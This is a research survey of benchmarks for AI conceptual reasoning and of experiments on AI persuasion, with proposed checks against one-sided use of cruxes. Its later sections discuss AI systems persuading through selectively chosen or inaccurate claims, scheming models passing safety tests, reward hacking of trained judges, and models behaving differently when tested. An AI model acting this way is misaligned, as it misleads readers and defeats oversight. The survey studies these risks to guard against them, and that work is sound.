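In the 2025 tests, newer and larger models generally judged critiques better. Cooper and colleagues measured how often a model put two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs that the expert had rated further apart. GPT-5 did best, with an error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Turning on a model's extended "thinking" mode made little difference. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this mode mainly on mathematics and programming, and that the training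 doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

### One main rater

Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, so a model's score mostly measures how well it agrees with one person. The best evidence that her ratings aren't merely personal comes from arguments that other people also rated. On 209 critiques in the 2025 version, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from her first ratings by an average of 0.139 on a measure that combines the dimensions, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5's.

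Cooper and three colleagues also independently rated a separate set of 52 critiques, and two other people rated some of them. They then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed, and resolved all but three of the large ones. They largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct, which supports the idea behind the dataset.

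One of the three remaining disagreements was over an intuition. The text claims that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. A critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that it is odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. The raters' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, partly because they disagreed about how compelling the comparison was.

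In another disputed case, the writer argues that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique is that people have a right to choose where they live. Its overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because raters disagreed about whether anyone proposing such a policy would already have considered that right. A critique that only repeats something the writer has considered should get a low score, but raters couldn't tell from the text what the writer had considered.

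The four people who rated the whole dataset were on the team that built it. Their agreement can't show that a MIRI theorist and a sceptical superforecaster would give the same ratings, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. According to an early release note, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, only a small minority of the items then concerned AI safety, decision theory or the team's other priorities, though the team planned to increase that share. High agreement across the dataset might therefore hide lower agreement on the questions that divide alignment researchers.

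### Central to a text or to a reader

Under the rubric, a critique can have a centrality of 1 if it points out an unstated premise that the argument needs. Cooper and colleagues compare this to questions on the American law school admission test that ask what a passage assumes.

But raters have to read each text fairly literally. If people who argue for X usually also believe Y, an attack on Y has a centrality of 0 unless the text itself argues for Y. For example, a text might claim only that one voting system is harder to manipulate than another. A critique that the first system elects more extremists would have a centrality of 0, even if the writer's real aim was to get that system adopted.

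This is a reasonable rule for rating texts, but it excludes many hidden cruxes. For example, someone might write that AI companies should publish their safety tests, but care about this only because they expect an intelligence explosion. They might lose interest in the policy if they were persuaded that there won't be one. A critique about intelligence explosions would still have a centrality of 0, because the text never mentions them.

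Centrality also depends on who is reading. In the earlier example of Ann and Ben, K was the claim that advanced systems will have hidden goals their developers didn't intend. Refuting K would reduce Ann's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 41% to 5%, and the second Ben's from 5.3% to 5%. These are falls of 88% and about 6%, so under the rubric the same attack on K has a centrality of 0.88 for Ann and 0.06 for Ben. A rater who gives it a single score has to choose one reader or average over several. A model could therefore match every expert rating in LMCA and still be unable to tell which claim would change a particular person's mind.

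### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026 the team, by then at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, combined LMCA with two other tests into a single score (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). LMCA makes up 60% of the score. ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent, and DTBench, which tests reasoning about decision theory, make up 20% each. Random guessing scores 0.

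Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on 10 August 2026, at 73.6 (95% confidence interval ±2.1). Its maker, Anthropic, collaborated on the index. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best achievable score is about 91, because noise in the expert ratings would limit even an ideal judge to about 85 on LMCA. With 100 on both of the other tests, that gives 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. If this continues, Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start reaching LMCA's ceiling around August 2027.

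The total doesn't show how well a model judges arguments. Suppose two models both score 73.6 overall and 97 on DTBench. If one scores 90 on ACCoRD and the other 50, their LMCA scores must be about 60 and 74. The second would be much better at judging critiques but would contradict itself more often.

According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A correlation ignores any constant difference between the two sets of ratings, so a model that rated every critique 0.3 higher than the experts did would score 100, even though many of the critiques it rated at 0.7 would be mediocre. A good LMCA score is evidence that a model can tell better critiques from worse ones, but someone who wants to know whether a particular critique is sound also has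 to check how much the model overrates critiques.

Scores on DTBench are already close to the maximum. Its 407 scored questions all have objectively correct answers and concern situations in which an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents will do, for example when it interacts with copies of itself. Random guessing gets 40% of them right, according to Epoch AI, and Claude Fable 5 got 98% right. Another 130 questions, which don't count towards the score, ask about attitudes, such as what a model recommends in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that divides decision theorists. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on DTBench without settling the dispute that leads researchers to study these problems.

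### Consistent probabilities

Checking whether a model's beliefs are consistent doesn't require experts to know the right answer. One of ACCoRD's constraints is that a claim A must be at least as probable as A and B together:

P(A) ≥ P(A and B).

The researchers ask one instance of a model for the probability of A and another instance for the probability of both A and B. Suppose one instance puts the chance that advanced AI systems will have hidden goals at 20%, and the other puts the chance that they will have hidden goals and cause a catastrophe at 30%. At least one answer must be wrong, because the systems have hidden goals in every future where both happen. People make the same mistake when extra detail makes a story sound more plausible.

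A model that answers 50% to every question satisfies the constraint that P(A and B) can't exceed P(A), because the two are equal. But it fails the stricter constraint that P(A and B) and P(A and not B) must add up to P(A), because its two answers add up to 100%, not 50%. ACCoRD has 18 types of constraint. Models generated nearly 14,000 individual constraints, but the index uses only the 567 that Cooper and colleagues checked and approved themselves.

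Inconsistent answers make it hard to use a model to look for cruxes. Suppose a model gives hidden goals a 20% chance, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if they exist and 5% if they don't. Its overall estimate should be 14%. If another instance gives 30%, the 16-point gap might come from an assumption that the questions didn't cover, or it might be an error. But passing the consistency checks doesn't show that a model's estimates are right. Ann and both versions of Ben are consistent, and their estimates range from 5.3% to 41%.

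Other tests also find frequent contradictions. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* gave 18 leading models 493 sets of logically related questions, 1,904 questions in total. The models answered individual questions reasonably well but often contradicted themselves within a set. They might accept a conditional statement but reject its contrapositive. For example, a model might agree that every scheming system will pass the test, but reject the claim that a system that fails the test isn't scheming.

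Larger models aren't always more consistent. If a specific claim implies a broader one, the broader claim must be at least as probable. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) found that smaller models were more likely than larger ones to follow this rule. According to the paper, this doesn't show that larger models reason worse overall, since they may become less consistent on one kind of constraint while improving in other ways.

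### Training a model to judge critiques

Expert ratings can also serve as training data. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, which is much smaller than the leading models. The researchers had it rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning, and took the average of the digits weighted by the probability the model gave each one. They then trained it to favour digits near the expert's rating.

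They repeated the experiment with five splits of the data into training and test sets. The retrained model ranked the test critiques better than the original in all five, and on average it closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8. A few hundred rated critiques were enough to produce this improvement, which suggests that the original model already had much of the ability but didn't use it when asked for a rating.

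Most of the improvement came from recognizing bad critiques. On one of the five test sets, the researchers looked at the critiques the expert had rated 0.1 or below.

| Author of the worthless critique | Number | Original model's average score | Scored 0.9 or more before training | Scored 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

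The difference between 29% and 10% may arise because the original model treated fluent, confident prose as a sign of quality, but the researchers point out that the way LMCA was built could also explain it. The dataset's developers used AI judges to filter model-written critiques, and deliberately included some that the judges disagreed about or rated highly. These critiques are therefore more likely to fool an AI judge than a random sample would be. The researchers think this effect is fairly weak, since nobody chose the critiques to fool Qwen in particular. Even so, the share of bad critiques that a model overrates may not be 29% in a fresh set of AI-written critiques.

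A judge with no failures in 58 attempts could still have a true failure rate as high as about 5%. The training method may also have contributed to the zeros, since it rewarded the model for giving some probability to the digits on either side of the expert's rating, which pulls average ratings away from the extremes. That can't be the whole explanation, because lowering every rating would not have improved the model's rankings.

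To check whether the model had only learned to recognize a writing style, the researchers had it rate reworded versions of the critiques, and it still did better than the original model. On Mandarin translations, it did worse than the original model on two of the five test sets. In a follow-up on one test set, training for four times as long improved its rankings in both languages. These results rule out memorized wording, but the model could still be relying on superficial features that rewording doesn't change.

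The researchers hope to use such a judge to train other models to write better arguments, and they expect reward hacking to be a major problem. The 0% figure comes from critiques that weren't written to exploit this judge, so it may not hold once another model learns to do so.

Some people object to the goal itself. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, the LessWrong writer williawa (2026) argues that current models are already somewhat misaligned, and that weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what stops them from scheming. Supporters of the research accept that better conceptual reasoning could make scheming more likely, but expect it to help safety research more. Both sides agree on the two effects but disagree about which is larger, and neither LMCA nor the index measures that.

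### Counterexamples written by models

Judging an argument is easier to test than writing one. To test writing, Cooper and colleagues can have one model write a new critique of a text in LMCA and another rate it after being shown the existing critiques and their expert ratings. They report that this produces fairly accurate ratings, but they haven't yet added it to the index. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tests models on the related task of finding cases that a definition gets wrong.

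They began with simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "friend" and "to lie". A model described a case that the current definition misclassified, another instance revised the definition to handle it, and the process repeated. For example, the first definition of a game was an activity done for fun. A model then described a stressed professional who plays poker without enjoying it. All five human raters (the two authors and three philosophy graduate students) agreed that poker was still a game and that the definition was therefore too narrow.

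Most of the models' counterexamples were worse than this. On average, the raters judged 32% of 60 counterexamples by Claude Opus 4.5 to be valid, while Opus 4.5 itself, acting as judge, accepted 60%. One that it accepted was children's make-believe without rules, offered against a definition that required a game to have rules. Opus 4.5 appealed to ordinary usage and to developmental psychologists, but four of the five people replied that make-believe without rules isn't a game.

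Opus 4.5's rejections were much more reliable than its approvals. It accepted 36 of the 60 counterexamples, and philosophers disagreed in 96 of their 180 individual verdicts on these (53%). It rejected the other 24, and philosophers disagreed in only 12 of 120 verdicts (10%).

The human raters often disagreed with each other as well. Drucker and Mahowald measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of humans, and was 0.42 between the model and the majority of humans. The model was therefore fairly good at telling better counterexamples from worse ones, but it accepted them far too readily.

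Further rounds didn't help. When three models from different companies took turns for 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. The share of counterexamples that Opus 4.5 judged valid fell from 48% to 9%, and the true share was probably lower because Opus 4.5 was a lenient judge. Its accuracy ratings for the definitions stopped rising after about two rounds, so better definitions probably don't explain the fall. By the end, most revisions responded to problems that didn't exist. The models tended to add exceptions for each new case, and showing them the earlier rounds made no clear difference.

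Drucker and Mahowald note that philosophers have improved their definitions of difficult concepts such as causation over long periods. But their study didn't have any people play the game for 50 rounds, so the models' lack of progress might be partly due to the game itself.

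## Experiments on persuasion, and checks against one-sided use of cruxes

An AI system that could find the beliefs a reader's opinion depends on could help the reader examine them. It could also use them to push the reader towards a conclusion someone else had chosen, without saying anything false.

### Persuading with true statements

One method of persuasion is to build on an assumption that the reader holds without noticing it. Suppose a manager is deciding whether to release a model and starts at even odds that it is safe. The manager has always assumed that an unsafe model would tend to fail safety tests. A writer who wants the model released reports, accurately, that it passed two tests. The manager treats the tests as independent and each pass as three times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, so the odds rise to 9 to 1, or a 90% chance that the model is safe. But if the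 real danger is a scheming model, which would pass both tests as reliably as a safe one, the results are no evidence either way and the manager should have stayed at 50%. A fact-checker would find no error in the report, because the manager supplied the mistaken premise.

A writer can also choose which cruxes to mention. A consideration's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the consideration is if a claim is true than if the claim is false, and a reader updates by multiplying their odds by this ratio. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and a full account would give them four independent considerations with likelihood ratios of 3, 2, 1/2 and 1/3.

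| Considerations the writer mentions | Reader's final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Only those with ratios of 3 and 2 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Only those with ratios of 1/2 and 1/3 | 1 to 6 | 14% |

A reader who ends at 86% has done the arithmetic correctly, but has treated the considerations the writer mentioned as the only ones. If the reader knew that there were four considerations and that the writer would leave out any unfavourable ones, the omission of the other two would be evidence that they were unfavourable. But readers of an argument about AI risk seldom know how many considerations there are.

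Knowing an individual reader's background model helps the writer when the same fact moves people in opposite directions, as it did for the two people who disagreed about whether a commentator was reliable. Suppose a second reader's likelihood ratios for the same four considerations are 1/3, 1/2, 2 and 3. The message that takes the first reader to 86% takes the second down to 14%, but the writer can bring the second reader to 86% as well by sending the other two considerations instead. If everybody reacts to the facts in the same direction, the writer can send everybody the same message and gains little from studying them individually. How much a reader's background model helps a persuader therefore depends on how differently people respond, which researchers can measure.

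### How persuasive AI systems are

Early comparisons found AI systems about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and concluded that language models can match human persuaders, but that their success depends strongly on the set-up. It included too few studies to show which features of the set-up mattered.

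Later models were more persuasive than people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those of a control group, who chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

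| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI system that had beaten them and looked at what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching did not make them significantly more persuasive.

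The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing inaccuracy. Their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

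Hackenburg and colleagues cannot say why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, people may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument a particular person is most receptive to. If the last explanation is right, an AI system can address a person's crux without knowing what it is. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of addressing the crux. At least one claim would then address it in 46% of conversations with 12 claims, and in 85% of conversations with 37.

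In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraising canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p over the control group's, while an AI system increased it by 21.3p. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

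Each participant in these experiments heard from one advocate with an assigned position, much like the reader who sees only two of the four considerations. But the participants did not then hear the opposing arguments, so the experiments cannot show how much of the shift depended on what the advocate left out.

### What makes an AI system persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested which features of an AI system make it persuasive. In the study, 19 language models talked to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, using one of eight strategies. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which restates a case in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing,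 which encourages people to talk about their own experience, both start from the listener's outlook, and both did worse than the plain instruction.

The most persuasive settings were often less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to concentrate on information, and 78% of the time with other instructions. But the false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told another model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A persuader that made only true claims might therefore be nearly as effective, and checking its facts would not make it harmless.

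The same team also trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how each reply would change a person's opinion, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 replies. This made freely available models about 2.3 points more persuasive. Nobody had to tell the model why a reply would work, so a system trained this way could learn to exploit an assumption that many people share even if no one has identified it, though the study did not look for such a case.

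### Whether tailoring helps

Worries about tailored persuasion predate these experiments. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) describes a possible "manipulation machine" that would target each person's particular vulnerabilities without human involvement. Evidence is mixed on whether AI systems persuade better when they know something about the individual.

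In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 raised the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent by 81%, compared with a human opponent who lacked it. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which could have been chance. Human opponents showed no clear benefit from having the information.

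This experiment is compatible with tailoring having no benefit or a large one, though many readers took it as proof that tailoring works. The paper originally reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with the information and GPT-4 without it, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that finding because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 49% increase in the odds with the information, with a 95% confidence interval from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase.

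Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no benefit from tailoring messages to individual readers. GPT-4 wrote short messages on four issues, using up to nine facts about each reader. The tailored messages moved opinion by an average of 4.8 points, and the best generic message moved it by 6.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. Using more facts about the reader didn't help either. One of their explanations is that GPT-4's model of what people in each group believe was wrong or stereotyped.

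The choice of comparison can change the apparent result. Messages tailored to the reader's real characteristics moved opinion on support for NATO by 5.6 points, compared with 1.0 for messages tailored to false characteristics and 8.4 for the generic message. Accurate tailoring therefore looks nearly six times as effective as false tailoring, but less effective than no tailoring. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found a similar pattern in appeals for donations. Appeals tailored to the wrong person did worse than the others in both of its studies, but correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in only one.

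Other results are also mixed. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found across seven small studies, with 1,788 participants in total, that messages from ChatGPT were more influential when they matched the reader's psychological profile. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and Margetts, who had earlier found no benefit from tailoring, agreed with their critics in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that their result does not show that tailoring can't work, and said they expected later experiments to find an advantage.

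"Tailoring" covers several things, which may explain part of the conflict. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) distinguishes between signalling that a message is meant for the reader, telling readers something about themselves, and matching the content to whatever determines how the reader will act. Only matched content comes close to using a crux. A person's age or party is a poor guide to what they assume about how trained systems generalize. How readers feel about a message is also a poor guide to how they will act. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI agent's conversational style changed people's trust in it and their sense of its empathy, without consistently changing how much they gave to charity.

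None of the studies described here tested alignment researchers, and none used a hidden premise to persuade. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues came closest. In one condition, participants wrote down why they held their view, and the model read the explanation before the conversation. The study's methods of tailoring increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and none increased it by more than one point. But the reasons people write down may not be the ones they rely on, as the supporter of dress codes discovered, so a system that found the real reasons might be more persuasive.

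It is just as hard to say how far the overall results apply to researchers. Participants in the 2026 experiments were adults recruited online, mostly without deep knowledge of the issue. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. People who have argued about AI risk for years may already have heard most of the 37 claims. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, weeks of discussion with well-informed opponents barely moved the sceptics' forecasts.

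### Why a change of opinion is not enough

All of these experiments measure success by how far people move on a scale. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues point out that this can't show why they moved (*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, 2026). Someone who goes from 7 to 4 on a question about immigration after talking to an AI system may have reconsidered the matter, or may have grown tired or deferred to something that sounded authoritative. Similarly, a reader may move by the same amount whether they have discovered a hidden crux or somebody has exploited it.

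Warning readers does not solve the problem. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings on political advertisements tailored to people's personalities, and the tailored advertisements kept a persuasive advantage. Readers who see such a warning learn that someone selected the message for them, but not what it leaves out or which of their assumptions it relies on. A useful check would have to show them at least one of these.

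### Asking both camps to confirm the crux

When a system identifies a possible crux, it can show the wording to people on both sides and ask whether the statement describes what they believe, and whether changing their mind about it would change their conclusion. This protects against cruxes that one side would call a caricature, and it shows people assumptions they hadn't noticed they were making. In the release example, a critic of the release would probably reject "the model passed two tests" as the point in dispute and propose "an unsafe model would fail these tests" instead.

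The nearest evidence comes from software that drafts joint statements. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues describe the Habermas Machine, which uses language models to write and repeatedly revise a statement for a group, with the aim of representing its collective view while preserving the minority's criticisms. Such a statement is not a crux, since it expresses what a divided group has in common, but much the same procedure could be used to get both sides to approve the wording of a crux. Willis (2026) argues in *Bridging the Divide* that language models could also point out when two people are reasoning within different frameworks. That is closer to finding a crux, but Willis supports the claim with philosophical argument, not experiments.

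People can approve a sentence because it is vague, as the *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" teams may have done with the word "deployed". People can also be wrong about themselves, so a denial like Abram Demski's doesn't settle whether the system or the person is mistaken. Approval of each sentence also doesn't prevent one-sided selection. Both camps could agree on the wording of all four considerations in the earlier example, and a writer could still send the reader only two.

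Requiring both camps to agree on the cruxes can also favour the camp with worse evidence. That camp can veto the question most likely to settle the dispute, or insist on one that nobody can answer. The published list would then make the two camps look evenly matched.

### Having the same system argue each side

Another check is to ask a system the same question in two separate conversations, telling it to argue for opposite conclusions and to list the cruxes each time. A one-sided system might list the considerations with ratios of 3 and 2 when arguing for the claim, and those with ratios of 1/2 and 1/3 when arguing against it. The two lists would have nothing in common, which would expose the selection. To pass, the system would have to list all four considerations both times, though it could still argue about how much weight they deserve.

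Some evidence suggests that systems will fail this test unless developers design them to pass it. Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, asked ChatGPT how to convince your parents that you need a new smartphone, and it listed tactics without asking whether the phone was necessary. When they asked whether a child should buy a new iPhone, it said this depended on factors such as the child's age and maturity and the family's finances. A user who asked only the first question would not have seen these considerations, though two questions can't show how often this happens. Musi and colleagues suggest giving an AI system several roles, including a "Socratic" one that challenges the user's starting assumptions. They published sample conversations but did not test whether such conversations improved anyone's reasoning.

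None of the studies described here has tried side-swapping on lists of cruxes. One obstacle is that a model may argue better for one side than the other. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when defending a position they already favoured, at least when another AI system was the judge. A model could therefore name the same cruxes in both conversations but clearly explain only those that support the side it favours. It could also have the same blind spot whichever side it takes, so matching lists would be falsely reassuring. A model that could tell it was being tested might also produce matching lists only during the test.

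The requirement can also be too strict, because a belief can be a crux for one person and hardly matter to another, as with Ann and the second Ben. Honest accounts of why Ann thinks the risk is high and why Ben doesn't would emphasize different beliefs. It would be better to ask the system for one combined list, showing how much each belief matters to each person, and to check that the list stays the same when the system argues the other side.

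### Recording forecasts before the conversation

Before reading an argument, a reader can write down how likely each candidate crux is, and how likely the conclusion would be if the crux were true or false. The reader can then calculate how much a change of mind about the crux should change the conclusion. Suppose a reader thinks a crux is 30% likely to be true, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% if it is true and 10% if it is false. The reader's overall estimate of the risk should be 19%. If an AI system then persuades the reader that the crux is 50% likely, the estimate should rise to 25%. If the reader reports 45% instead, the crux accounts for only six points of the 26-point increase, and something else accounts for the other 20.

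The reader may have learned a good new reason to expect catastrophe if the claim is true, or may just have been swayed by a fluent argument. We can't tell which from the figures alone, but they show which part of the reader's reasoning to examine. Writing them down may also help the reader notice an assumption. If someone had asked the manager in the release example how often an unsafe model would pass the tests, the manager might have realized that the answer depended on the kind of unsafe model.

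The Forecasting Research Institute collected conditional forecasts of this kind to measure the value of possible cruxes, not to detect manipulation. Experiments on persuasion usually record only an opinion before and after. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded somewhat more in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants chose between two statements about a technology and gave their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after reading an argument. About half started with a correct general belief about the technology and half with a mistaken one, so the researchers could count how often an argument corrected people and how often it misled them.

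In that study, the AI systems doing the arguing never saw the participants' starting beliefs. Anyone who uses this check would need the same precaution, because a reader's conditional forecasts reveal much of their background model. A persuader who saw those forecasts would know which claims to raise and which to avoid.

The check also depends on which cruxes are listed. Readers can't make forecasts about a crux that nobody has thought of, and a persuader who draws up the list can exclude the same considerations they left out of the argument. People's answers can also be unstable, as suggested by the gap between answers to the quick and longer versions of one question in the Institute's study. A difference of a few points between a predicted and a reported forecast would therefore mean very little.

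### Debate before judges with prior beliefs

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Each side has a reason to bring up what the other leaves out, so if one debater mentions only the considerations with ratios of 3 and 2, the other should mention the remaining two. A debater can also attack an assumption the judge has not noticed. Of the four checks, debate has the most experimental evidence.

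Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 whose truth experts had established. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued against each other for three rounds. In others, a single copy argued for an answer that was wrong about half the time. Judges could question the model in both kinds of session.

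The sessions with a single adviser show how much one-sided argument can do.

| Judge's answer at the start | Answer the adviser argued for | Judges who ended up right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18.9% |

When an adviser was wrong, about half of the judges who had started with the correct answer abandoned it, even though they could ask the adviser questions. Among judges with mainstream views, 39.5% kept the right answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptical judges. Overall, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% among judges who heard a single adviser and rose from 63.2% to 70.1% among those who heard a debate.

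The benefit depended on the judges' prior beliefs. Judges with mainstream views were 15 points more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. For sceptical judges, the difference was 4.7 points and could have been due to chance. So the experiment gives good evidence that debate protects people with mainstream views from a misleading adviser, but not that it protects sceptics.

Carro and colleagues tried a similar method with 507 people and ten less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. Each person judged only one argument. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A single adviser made no significant difference.

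Their experiment also came close to testing background models. A person who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to misjudge many specific claims about them. After a debate on one such claim, the researchers asked some participants about a different one. If the debate had corrected the general belief, participants should have done better on the new claim too. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues describe this as a benefit that carried over, but the change was far from statistically significant, so debate may correct an answer without correcting the belief behind it.

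Replacing the human judges with AI systems gave inconsistent results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could have been due to chance. AI judges also tend to overrate bad critiques written by other models, and a debater could learn to exploit this. Carro and colleagues cite a study in which debaters trained against an AI judge learned a similar exploit.

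Using several judges might help, since an argument that exploits one person's assumption may fail with someone who doesn't share it. Among human judges, panels that used weighted voting reached the highest accuracy, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. But discussion did not always help. In panels of similar judges, minorities with the right answer switched more often than minorities with the wrong answer, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. In diverse panels, minorities with the wrong answer switched more often. A panel drawn entirely from one school of thought about AI risk may therefore be a poor judge of arguments that rely on its members' shared assumptions.

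Debate can also create a false balance. Suppose that five independent considerations favour a claim, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and one counts against it with a ratio of 1/2. A reader who started at even odds and saw all six would reach 16 to 1, or 94%. If the rules give each side time for only one point, the two points cancel out and the judge stays at 50%, even though both debaters were honest. In the COVID-19 experiment, debate turned a right answer into a wrong one in 8.6% of sessions with mainstream judges, compared with 22.9% with a single adviser. The 8.6% amounts to about one in eight of the judges who had started out right.

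Longer debates would reduce this problem, but only if the debaters know the missing considerations. Both sides in these experiments were copies of the same model, so they probably had similar gaps in their knowledge. Every question had a known answer, so researchers could see which judges had been misled. But most questions that divide alignment researchers have no known answer, so a judge who ended a debate at 50% could not tell whether the evidence was evenly balanced or only the speaking time was.
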